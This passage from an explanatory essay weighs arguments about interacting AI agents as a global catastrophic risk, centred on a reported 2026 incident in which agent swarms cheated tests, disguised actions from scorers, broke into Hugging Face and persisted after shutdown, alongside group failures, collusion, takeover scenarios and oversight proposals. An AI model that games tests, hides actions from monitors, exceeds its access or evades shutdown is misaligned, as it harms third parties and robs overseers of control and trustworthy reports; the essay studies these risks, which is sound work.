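Cotra's comparison supports this premise. At the start of 2026, the typical known case was a single agent that altered a test or found the answers. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together on far more ambitious and deceptive schemes, so the behaviour seems to have got worse as the models got better. But this compares only two points in time, and the second was unusual because, as Franzen notes, OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. There is also some evidence against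 the premise, since in Anthropic's simulated exercise its newer models were much less willing than Mythos 5 to take a severely harmful action.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, gives a more general reason to expect the premise to hold. It argues that AI far beyond human ability is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals", and that if researchers build it with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The argument doesn't require a swarm, because one such system would be dangerous enough.

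Amodei's premise is that, at the current pace, alignment work won't catch up before models reach critical levels of capability. He can't mean that misalignment is unchangeable, because he thinks even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Agents that cheat on a test also won't necessarily try to seize the internet. The July agents were trying to get a passing score, and a more capable swarm with the same aim might cheat more neatly, without harming anyone else. Advocates of the view can reply that extra computers, money and freedom from monitoring help with almost any aim. The July attack is decent evidence for this reply. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so a trivial aim led them to break into a real company.

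The other premise is that defence does not keep pace. A botnet persists only if defenders fail to remove it, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access fairly quickly, on 13 July. Two sceptics quoted by ABC News blame the whole episode on lax security. If they are right, defenders still have some easy improvements to make. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he expects AI to be among the best tools for defence.

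The advocates doubt the defenders mainly because agents may learn to hide what they do. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined showed an agent disguising some of its actions. The cases they found were small and fairly obvious tests, aimed at the automated scorer rather than people, but the researchers couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. People are already using AI to find out what other AI did, which works only as long as the AI doing the checking is trustworthy.

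Patel's interview with Cotra is subtitled "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Cotra worries that future swarms will cover their tracks better, or that companies will play down the problem. She may be right, but this makes her view hard to test, because a year without reported incidents could mean either that agents are behaving well or that they are hiding their misbehavior. Outsiders with good access to the companies would have a better chance of telling which.

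### What the advocates ask for

Amodei's September plan would start by having each leading AI company give independent evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

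Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same a few hours later. By November, Amodei had reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. The commitment did not require the company to slow its training.

Evaluators can't stop a swarm by themselves, but they could make it harder for a company to miss or conceal one. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI did not confirm its agents' role in the July attack until five days after Hugging Face had reported the break-in. Embedded evaluators would also face pressures, though. Wijk and colleagues say that their work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

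The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei admits that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which raises the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei calls the overall goal "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In his November essay, he turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI development from becoming fully self-improving, and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. The speed limits are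 most directly relevant to Cotra's scenario, in which compromised agents gain control by helping to build their successors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States could start pacing now without waiting for other countries. Against Moloch describes the group's four options, which range from imperfect measures that governments could adopt very quickly to strong ones that would need a lot of preparation.

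Amodei opposes a full pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Bensinger and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely, and call for a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" to avert catastrophe. They and Amodei disagree largely about whether a year or two of extra research would be enough.

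## The view that well-behaved agents could fail as a group

The revolt that Amodei, Cotra and others fear would begin with agents that pursue something their operators don't want. Other researchers fear a disaster in which every agent is aligned with its developers and users, but the way the agents affect one another causes harm.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, give two reasons to expect trouble. The first is that agents that are aligned individually won't necessarily be aligned as a group. The second is that aligned agents will have to share markets and websites with agents that are less aligned, or not aligned at all. The first claim is bolder, because it would hold even if every developer succeeded in aligning its own agents.

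Hammond and colleagues add that aligning each agent with its own user can't prevent conflict between users who want different things. They also criticize developers for still building and testing AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

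| Failure | Do people want cooperation? | The agents' goals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Yes | The same | Two cars block an ambulance |
| Conflict | Yes | Different but overlapping | Dinner agents hold every table in town |
| Collusion | No | Usually competing | Petrol stations stop undercutting each other |

Miscoordination is the simplest way that well-behaved agents could fail as a group. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and Indian drivers pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but a road with both kinds of driver may stay blocked. Hammond and colleagues simulated this with two older models, each trained on one country's rule. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating,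 except when the agents have no time to communicate.

Conflict is harder to train away, because the agents have a reason to behave as they do. Suppose the dinner agent reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose on the night and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but if every agent does it, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any result where the agents had partly different goals and some other result would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Wars and overfished lakes both fit this definition. More capable agents might negotiate a better result, but they might also be better at reserving tables before other agents can.

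In collusion, agents cooperate against the public's interest. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. It set prices using past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in places with two competing stations, and by 9% across all places with more than one. The programs probably learned not to undercut each other, without anyone telling them to. Each program served its operator well, but drivers paid for the higher margins. The evidence is indirect and concerns software much simpler than a modern agent, but it comes from a real market.

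### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely, largely regardless of the agents' goals.

Information asymmetry means that one agent knows something another doesn't. For example, a used-car seller knows whether the car is sound, but the buyer can't trust the seller's word, so a sale that would have suited both falls through. Making the agents smarter doesn't necessarily fix this, because the seller still has a reason to mislead. Problems of commitment and trust arise when agents can't make believable promises, or make promises so rigid that they can't back out of a mistake. Multi-agent security covers the new weaknesses that groups create. For example, several models with working safeguards may together complete a task that none of them would have done alone.

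The other four factors carry most of the argument about catastrophe.

**Network effects.** A small change in a few members of a network, or in the connections between them, can greatly change what the whole network does. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks larger and faster, and to add connections because a general agent can interact with almost anyone.

Errors pass along these connections and accumulate. Suppose the dinner agent hands its instructions to a second agent, which hands them to a third, and so on, and each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the note about a guest's nut allergy. After ten handovers, the note has only about a 60% chance of surviving, even though a test of any single agent would find it 95% reliable.

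The Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when copies of one model share a mistake, the result can look exactly like success. If five copies check a contract and all miss the same clause, the operator sees five confident approvals.

It can also be hard to tell which members of a network matter most. Hammond and colleagues note that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid aren't always the largest or the most heavily loaded. Checking only the largest and busiest AI agents could therefore miss the one most likely to cause a wider failure.

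**Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that react to each other can push a system further and further from a sensible state. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

Invented numbers can illustrate such a loop. Suppose one bot always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 30% more than the first bot. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.29 (0.99 × 1.3) in every round, so a $50 book passes $24 million in round 52.

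The textbook case did no harm because nobody had to buy the book. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply the same kind of reasoning to an electricity grid whose AI agents trade power. They think a mistake in such a grid could cause a widespread blackout. In their scenarios, agents herd together and make prices swing, quietly collude, or produce chaotic markets because different kinds of agent react to each other. These scenarios are hypothetical, but simpler programs have already destabilised a large market, in the 2010 flash crash.

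**Emergent agency.** A group may acquire an ability or a goal that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives a mundane example of an emergent ability, in which four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent delegates the parts. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures, and a fourth runs the analysis. The first agent then writes the summary.

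An emergent goal is more alarming but much less well established. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which can have aims that differ from those of the people in them. In an August essay on that summer's swarm, *AI: the swarm is here*, the researcher Andrea Baronchelli argues that a group can remember, learn and solve problems without a central mind. Baronchelli describes what happened as coordination and "not an awakening", which seems right. The swarm is evidence that groups gain abilities, but because its agents were already breaking rules, it provides little evidence about whether well-behaved agents would acquire a bad goal by working together.

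**Selection pressures.** Developers keep the versions of an agent that score well, and customers keep the ones that save them money. If unwelcome behaviour improves scores or saves money, it can spread without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safer agents will be at a disadvantage. Careful checking takes time and computing power, so a careful agent may cost more and respond more slowly than a careless one. Customers who can't see the difference in safety will pick the cheaper agent.

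### The fishing boats

Bariach and Law illustrate selection with a story. A hundred fishing boats leave harbour, and a voice on the radio tells them to turn back because someone has sighted whales. Ninety boats obey and ten carry on. By afternoon, only the ten have a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

A small model gives one possible answer. Its figures are invented and don't come from the essay. The model has 100 agents in place of the boats. The 10 that ignore the warning earn 1.1 per round, and the 90 that heed it earn 1.0. The cautious agents do much better here than in the story, where they earn nothing. After each round, operators copy agents in proportion to what they earned.

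The rule-breakers start with 0.1 of the population and the others with 0.9. Each round multiplies the rule-breakers by 1.1 and the others by 1.0, so the rule-breakers' share after *n* rounds is

0.1 × 1.1^*n* / (0.1 × 1.1^*n* + 0.9)

They become the majority once 1.1^*n* is greater than 9, which happens in round 24. Only the mix of agents changes, so a developer who retested each one would find it behaving exactly as before.

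Now suppose that someone charges the rule-breakers a penalty in every round.

| Round | Share with no penalty | Share with a penalty of 0.05 | Share with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 22% | 15% | 4% |
| 24 | 52% | 26% | 1% |
| 50 | 93% | 56% | Under 0.1% |

The gain from ignoring the warning is 0.1. A smaller penalty only slows the rule-breakers down, and at 0.05 they still take over in round 46. A larger penalty makes them earn less than the others, so their share shrinks towards zero. The penalty here is the average over all violations, including undetected ones, so if inspectors catch one violation in twenty, the fine has to be more than 2.0, or about two rounds' earnings.

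Better training of individual agents helps less. If developers cut the number of rule-breakers at the start from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, the takeover moves from round 24 to round 49. That delay is useful, but the takeover still happens unless developers get the number to exactly zero and keep it there. This is the best argument for working on the environment as well as on the agents.

The model assumes that breaking the rule is equally profitable however many agents do it, whereas real boats would soon run out of fish. It also assumes that operators look only at earnings, agents never change their behaviour, no new kinds of agent arrive, and chance has no effect. If the gain shrank as more agents broke the rule, their share might settle below half. If cautious agents started to imitate the successful ones, the takeover would come sooner.

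The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Governments would have more than two decades to introduce a fine if a round lasted a year, but only about a day if it lasted an hour.

### How far the argument could go

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines software that can run most of a company. Competition pushes firms to adopt it, because those that don't fall behind. The automated firms trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction and robot-made goods, until they can operate without any outside company. Critch calls this network the "production web".

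It makes a huge range of cheap goods, which is one reason nobody stops it. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and lawyers struggle to show that customers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, everyone depends on them and the factories are well defended. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short, and humans die out.

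Critch tells three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one, engineers lose theirs first in another, and banks automate to keep up in the third. All three end the same way because the same competitive pressure drives them. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company in the production web would leave room for another. Critch thinks people need to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the individual systems.

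Readers objected that the companies' software sounds misaligned in the ordinary way. If a program running a company really served its owners, it would warn them about what was coming, and it would put great effort into growing food once food was scarce. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board that fears losing to competitors tells its program to check in less often. The program then makes more decisions alone, and those decisions move a little further from what the board would have chosen. Every board might prefer that all the companies slow down, but none can arrange it.

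This reply is convincing for the early part of the story, since companies make such trade-offs now, but less so for the end, where supposedly well-aligned programs let their owners run out of air. Capable agents that served their owners would also have strong reason to negotiate a truce for them. Critch wants more research on that kind of bargaining and thinks it is unlikely to happen by default.

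In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a less conspicuous route to catastrophe, which they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its voters, and voters with less influence find it harder to change how the economy works. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody planned it. The main cause is that AI replaces people, and interaction among agents plays a smaller part than in the production web.

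Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned with a sudden jump in ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do, but they argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents that hand each task to whichever of them does it best. Companies have a reason to build such networks, because the most advanced model is expensive and a cheap specialist is often good enough. People might even be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives.

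Developers test single systems before release, but a patchwork of agents has no release before which it could be tested. It could form when someone introduces a better way of distributing tasks among existing agents, and there might be no clear moment when it becomes generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups routinely solve but single agents can't, and for tightly connected clusters of agents that persist.

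Part of their case is weaker now. At the end of 2025, they could point out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, so it was natural to expect generality to come from groups of models. Single models have since become much more capable, and a patchwork no longer looks like the obvious first route to generality. Their argument about cost has held up better.

### From a local failure to a worldwide one

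The documented cases, such as higher petrol prices, fall far short of a global catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose examples "at a more modest scale" than the disasters other researchers have imagined. To reach global scale, the harm would have to spread beyond the market or network where it starts.

Darius and colleagues distinguish systemic risks that strike suddenly from those that damage a society gradually. The two would have to spread differently. A sudden failure could spread because copies of the same model run in many places, or because one system depends on another, as banks depend on electricity. But engineers have built barriers against such cascades. Exchanges can halt trading, and grid operators can disconnect a failing region. To cause a global catastrophe, a sudden failure would have to get past these barriers in many countries at about the same time.

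Slow erosion avoids those barriers because no single day looks like an emergency. It can also spread across borders through competition. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and prosper, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. In the fishing model, a fine in one harbour doesn't help much if boats can land their catch in another. However, slow erosion also gives people years to notice and react.

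The worst case would be a failure that happens as fast as a crash but goes unnoticed, like slow erosion. A patchwork AGI that formed overnight without anyone recognising it would be such a failure, which is partly why Tomašev and colleagues want people to monitor for one now. They also say their proposals are meant for a future large-scale network of agents, not today's agents.

### Don't markets and institutions already handle this?

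The world economy functions even though people and companies are often greedy, careless or badly informed. Contracts, reputations, fines and courts make bad conduct expensive. A restaurant that makes its guests ill loses customers even before an inspector arrives. In the fishing model, each of these corresponds to a penalty of more than 0.1 for breaking the rules. The people and companies that operate AI agents are already subject to the law.

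Even researchers who take the danger seriously accept some of this. Hammond and colleagues think AI could help settle disputes and monitor agreements. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful system, because dealings between agents can be recorded, taxed or blocked, while the reasoning inside a single model is hard to inspect.

The reply is that institutions need time and enforcement to work, and there may be too little of either where agents are concerned. A court case takes years. The petrol stations' software raised prices in a country with well-established competition law, and programs that learn to avoid a price war without agreeing to do so may not be breaking that law. Bariach and Law write that the waters agents are entering have "no harbourmaster, fines or reputations". If an agent got a bad reputation, its operator could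 replace it with a copy under a new name. It's also hard to decide whom to fine when thousands of agents each contribute a little to some harm.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a patchy order in which a few big platforms govern their own agents tightly and nobody has the authority to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer something closer to how markets work, with different institutions holding different powers. The paper's proposed practical test is whether someone harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach anyone able to put it right.

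The reply shows that today's institutions have gaps, but not that the gaps can't be filled. Governments have adapted competition and financial law to new technology before. The two sides differ mostly about timing. Ordinary law could handle many of the problems if most agents have traceable owners before they run much of the economy. Otherwise, institutions will have to catch up with agents that change much faster than they do.

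### What its holders ask for

The most common request is for developers to test agents in groups. The 2026 Singapore research agenda recommends testing for behaviour that appears only when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests, and testing across deployments that share a model or a tool. Commercial secrecy is an obstacle. Companies are reluctant to let rivals probe their agents, and testing one company's agents alone can't show how they would treat another's.

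Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million in June, with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's research agency ARIA. The call has four priorities: realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces; research on how networks of agents gain abilities or become unstable; infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment; and ways to monitor and control large populations of agents in use. Google DeepMind says that researchers lack the tools to predict or measure sudden changes in what a group of agents can do.

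Nobody can fine an agent they can't trace, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving each agent an unforgeable digital ID linked to a verified legal owner, and extending this to any agents it creates. An agent's reputation could then carry over from one deal to the next. The system would have to stop operators from registering again to escape a bad record, or creating fake agents to vouch for their own.

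Tomašev and colleagues would also require agents to put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. This is a practical version of the fishing model's penalty, and the deposit would have to be large enough to make up for the times when offenders aren't caught.

The Singapore agenda finds more agreement on identity than on most other parts of this infrastructure. But compliance is uneven, and some popular agents ignore the files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access. Tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour are less developed and mostly work inside one company's system.

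The third request is for rules in the environments that agents share. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes economies of agents that people design from those that arise unplanned, and sealed economies from those open to the wider world. Current trends lead to an unplanned, fully open economy, in which agents join the existing human one. High-risk sectors might instead require agents to perform well in a sealed economy first.

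Tomašev and colleagues offer several rules for a designed one:

- **Charges for harm to others.** An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. It would pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new.
- **Circuit breakers.** If activity suddenly surged, the system would slow particular agents down or make their transactions dearer, and in the worst case would pause everything that wasn't essential.
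- **Safety certificates.** Customers could see which agents had passed strict checks and pay more for them, so that careful agents would no longer lose business to careless ones.
- **Separate compartments.** Agents that run code, for example, would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach agents that handle sensitive data.

Some developers already apply simpler limits in their own products. The Singapore agenda mentions caps on how many agents can run at once in a session and on how many times a task can pass between agents.

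Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that these rules have problems. Agents may make far more transactions than people can review, so human approval could become a formality. AI judges could check whether an agent had kept its side of a contract, but other agents might manipulate the judges. Sealing the agents' economy off from real money and infrastructure would be safest, but it would also remove most of the reason for having one, because agents are valuable for what they do in the outside world. Every channel that lets them act there could also let a failure out.

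## The case against treating interacting agents as a global catastrophic risk

The incidents of 2026 did not make everyone worry about groups of agents. Some critics think AI companies skipped basic precautions and then blamed the software. Others think the internet is too varied for any group of agents to take over, or that agents will restrain each other. These arguments are independent, and few of the people who make them consider AI harmless.

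### Negligence by AI companies

Vishal Misra, a vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University, says in an Associated Press story that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He says the sandboxes had extremely lax security and the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, calls the attack on Hugging Face an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so this criticism doesn't come only from OpenAI's opponents.

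Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They count 64 days between the first warning sign and the last shutdown, working mainly from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | Kept the agents running |
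| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed an administrator-level break-in on an internal system | Made partial fixes, then resumed the test |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July |
| 23–29 July | Hugging Face had made the attack public a week earlier | Shut down the research models, then found one still active |

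Nguyen and colleagues see these events as conventional failures of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible in court. They also point out that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work. The timeline supports their view, since the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened if staff had stopped the test in June.

But negligence better explains how the agents got out than what they did next. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED notes. Misra could still be right about the training, because training can reward a habit that nobody asked for. But then the agents are flawed as well as the sandbox, and a better sandbox wouldn't fix the agents.

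Negligence also tends to recur. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, thinks competition gives companies little incentive to add safety controls on their own. Suppose 20 companies test dangerous agents, and each has a 5% chance of a serious lapse in a given year. If the lapses are independent, there is about a 64% chance of at least one that year, even if each would be easy to prevent.

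Probably the best reply comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists who accept most of the argument. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they agree that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they argue that applying 30-year-old security methods to agents is not enough. They write that keeping agents under control is "not a solved problem" and that more capable agents will need better methods than today's.

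### The word "rogue"

Many news reports described the July agents as "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines but obscures more important issues.

One of those issues is who should answer for the harm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model's outputs result from people's decisions and reflect no independent intent. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the July attack. If investigators concentrate on why the model behaved as it did, they may strengthen OpenAI's legal defense.

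Archer and Suhendra give a more philosophical version of this argument in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They see a contradiction in the usual fear of a system clever enough to outwit everyone yet unable to notice that its instructions have become absurd. In their view, noticing such things is part of what makes an intelligence general.

Archer and Suhendra argue that when an AI agent seems to rebel, the cause is a limit of its intelligence. Suppose an agent asked to book dinner finds every restaurant full, so it breaks into a booking system and deletes someone else's reservation. A person would probably stop to ask whether a dinner was worth that. Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders" because, in their view, the agent is just continuing a story that the earlier text began. They conclude that it can't step back from the plan and so can't take responsibility for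 it.

That may be right, but the person who lost the reservation was still harmed. An agent that can't step back from a bad plan might be more dangerous because it can't, and Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses real risks. Software also doesn't need to want anything to spread widely. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, gives the example of the worm, or self-copying program, that the student Robert Morris released in 1988. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

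Describing agents as having purposes can also be useful. Moody's own article quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on a test in which an agent invented human identities to get malicious code approved. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A security team that thinks of this agent as trying to avoid discovery will probably predict its next move better than one that thinks of it as a broken tool. Neither description settles whether the agent has a mind or makes the people who run it less responsible.

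### A divided internet

Amodei forecasts a swarm that seizes computers across the internet, but the Associated Press reports that some experts find such a takeover far-fetched because the internet consists of many networks with different owners, software and defences. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, call the internet an "archipelago of walled gardens". Many platforms already use technical barriers to keep agents out, and some ban them in their terms of service or sue their developers. Pattison and colleagues regret this, because they want people to be able to send agents to any service they could use themselves.

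John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same Associated Press story that hardware is another obstacle. The most capable models need massive data centres, so few places could run them. A group of agents could hijack a million home computers and still be unable to run a copy of its own model. Thickstun would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could keep copying itself onto other systems as people shut it down.

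Some evidence of this kind exists, though for weaker models. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a research prototype that ran on easily accessible AI models and could spread between devices. Older worms usually relied on one flaw, so computers without it were safe from them. An expert quoted in Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) explains that an AI-driven worm can try any flaw it finds. The variety of systems on the internet is therefore a weaker defence than it used to be.

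The prototype doesn't refute Thickstun, because a model that is easy to obtain and run is less capable than the July agents. But the gap in ability may not last. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported in July that open models, which anyone can download, were widely seen as three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack. The need for large computers may last longer, since a downloaded model can be just as demanding to run.

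The internet is also less divided than its number of owners might suggest. Barriers between platforms leak, and Pattison and colleagues observe that ways around each new defence soon appear. The separate networks also share a lot of software. BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* reports that AI models have revealed critical flaws, some decades old, in trusted systems that underlie the internet.

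In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world because many organisations depended on the same few suppliers. Large companies can strengthen their defences against attacks, but the Associated Press notes that patching software can take years at smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water systems.

Division is therefore a good argument against a group seizing and keeping the whole internet, but a weaker one against widespread damage. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil takes a similar middle position in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026). She thinks AI agents could take down the internet, and modern life with it, but doesn't believe the stories in which they kill everyone.

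In some catastrophe scenarios, agents behave perfectly until people have given them control of money, power grids and weapons. O'Neil replies that real agents constantly make mistakes and break into things. People would presumably notice this before giving them that control. The argument gets weaker if agents become more reliable, or if competition pushes companies to rely on agents they know are faulty.

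### AI as a normal technology

Even if agents can do widespread damage, institutions might learn to prevent or contain it, as they have with other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case for AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

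Their September 2026 essay applies this to the summer's incidents, which they consider "primarily a security story". They object to assuming that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, as though endless dangers would follow. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

They also see the summer as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' bad behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small. If dangerous abilities keep arriving gradually, there should be more such warnings, and time to act on them.

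*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to an earlier step in the reasoning, where Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Electricity took decades to spread, but it could not look for ways around a fuse, as an AI system might look for ways around its safeguards.

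Kapoor and Narayanan's list of their mistakes may be an even better reply. They say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. These admissions matter because institutions can absorb a technology only if the companies involved do their part, whether voluntarily or because they are forced to.

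Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that agents will shift the balance between attack and defence towards attackers, and they call for urgent action. Their position is closer to Amodei's than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. They still expect warnings to come before disasters, but one early warning doesn't guarantee another.

### Whether many agents would check one another

Having a large number of agents could be a protection, though the case for alarm usually treats it as a danger. The engineer Eric Drexler made an early version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for a limited kind of task, instead of one all-purpose agent. People who don't trust one system could then have others check its work. A group of systems could deceive them only by telling the same story, and Drexler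 thought developers could make that very difficult by building systems that differ from one another.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose ten agents inspect a program, and each misses one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the ten are copies that all miss the same faults, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single agent.

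Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Say that a share *c* of all faults fools every checker, and that each checker misses any other fault independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *n* checkers miss a fault is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*n*

The table keeps each checker's overall miss rate at one in ten and changes only the share of faults that fools everyone.

| Faults that fool every checker | Missed by all of three checkers | Missed by all of ten checkers |
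|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 507 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If each checker misses one fault in ten, and one fault in a hundred gets past all of them, ten checkers miss about a hundred million times as many faults as they would if their mistakes were independent. Going from three checkers to ten makes almost no difference. Someone with three similar checkers would gain more from adding one that makes different mistakes than from adding seven more of the same kind.

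The same reasoning applies to agents that fail while doing other work. Take ten systems, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one system fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. If the systems are identical and face the same conditions, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail together. Both cases average one failure a year. Diversity makes local failures more frequent and a worldwide failure much rarer, which lowers the risk of global catastrophe as long as one failure doesn't set off the others.

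To be diverse, the checkers would need different underlying models, not just different brand names. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on three model families. Ten products might therefore provide at most three independent checks, and probably fewer, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

The checkers would also need different sources of information, since a forged document can fool several unrelated models at once. Each would have to finish its check before seeing the others' results, or the first mistake could spread to the rest. Ideally, some checks wouldn't use a language model. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI similarly calls for security controls that prevent, detect and limit attacks independently of one another.

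An operator could measure some of this by planting known faults and counting how many get past every checker. But if the checkers together caught all of 1,000 planted faults, the operator could conclude only that their joint miss rate was probably below about 3 in 1,000. No practical test could confirm a rate like one in ten billion. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones.

A checker also has to report what it finds. In July, most of the agents established on the message board joined the attack instead of reporting it. This is evidence against the idea that agents will restrain one another without being told to. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's proposal, because these agents were working on security tasks, not checking each other, and many were copies of one model. The protection Drexler proposes has to be designed, and would not appear just because the number of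 agents grew.

### Whether defenders keep up

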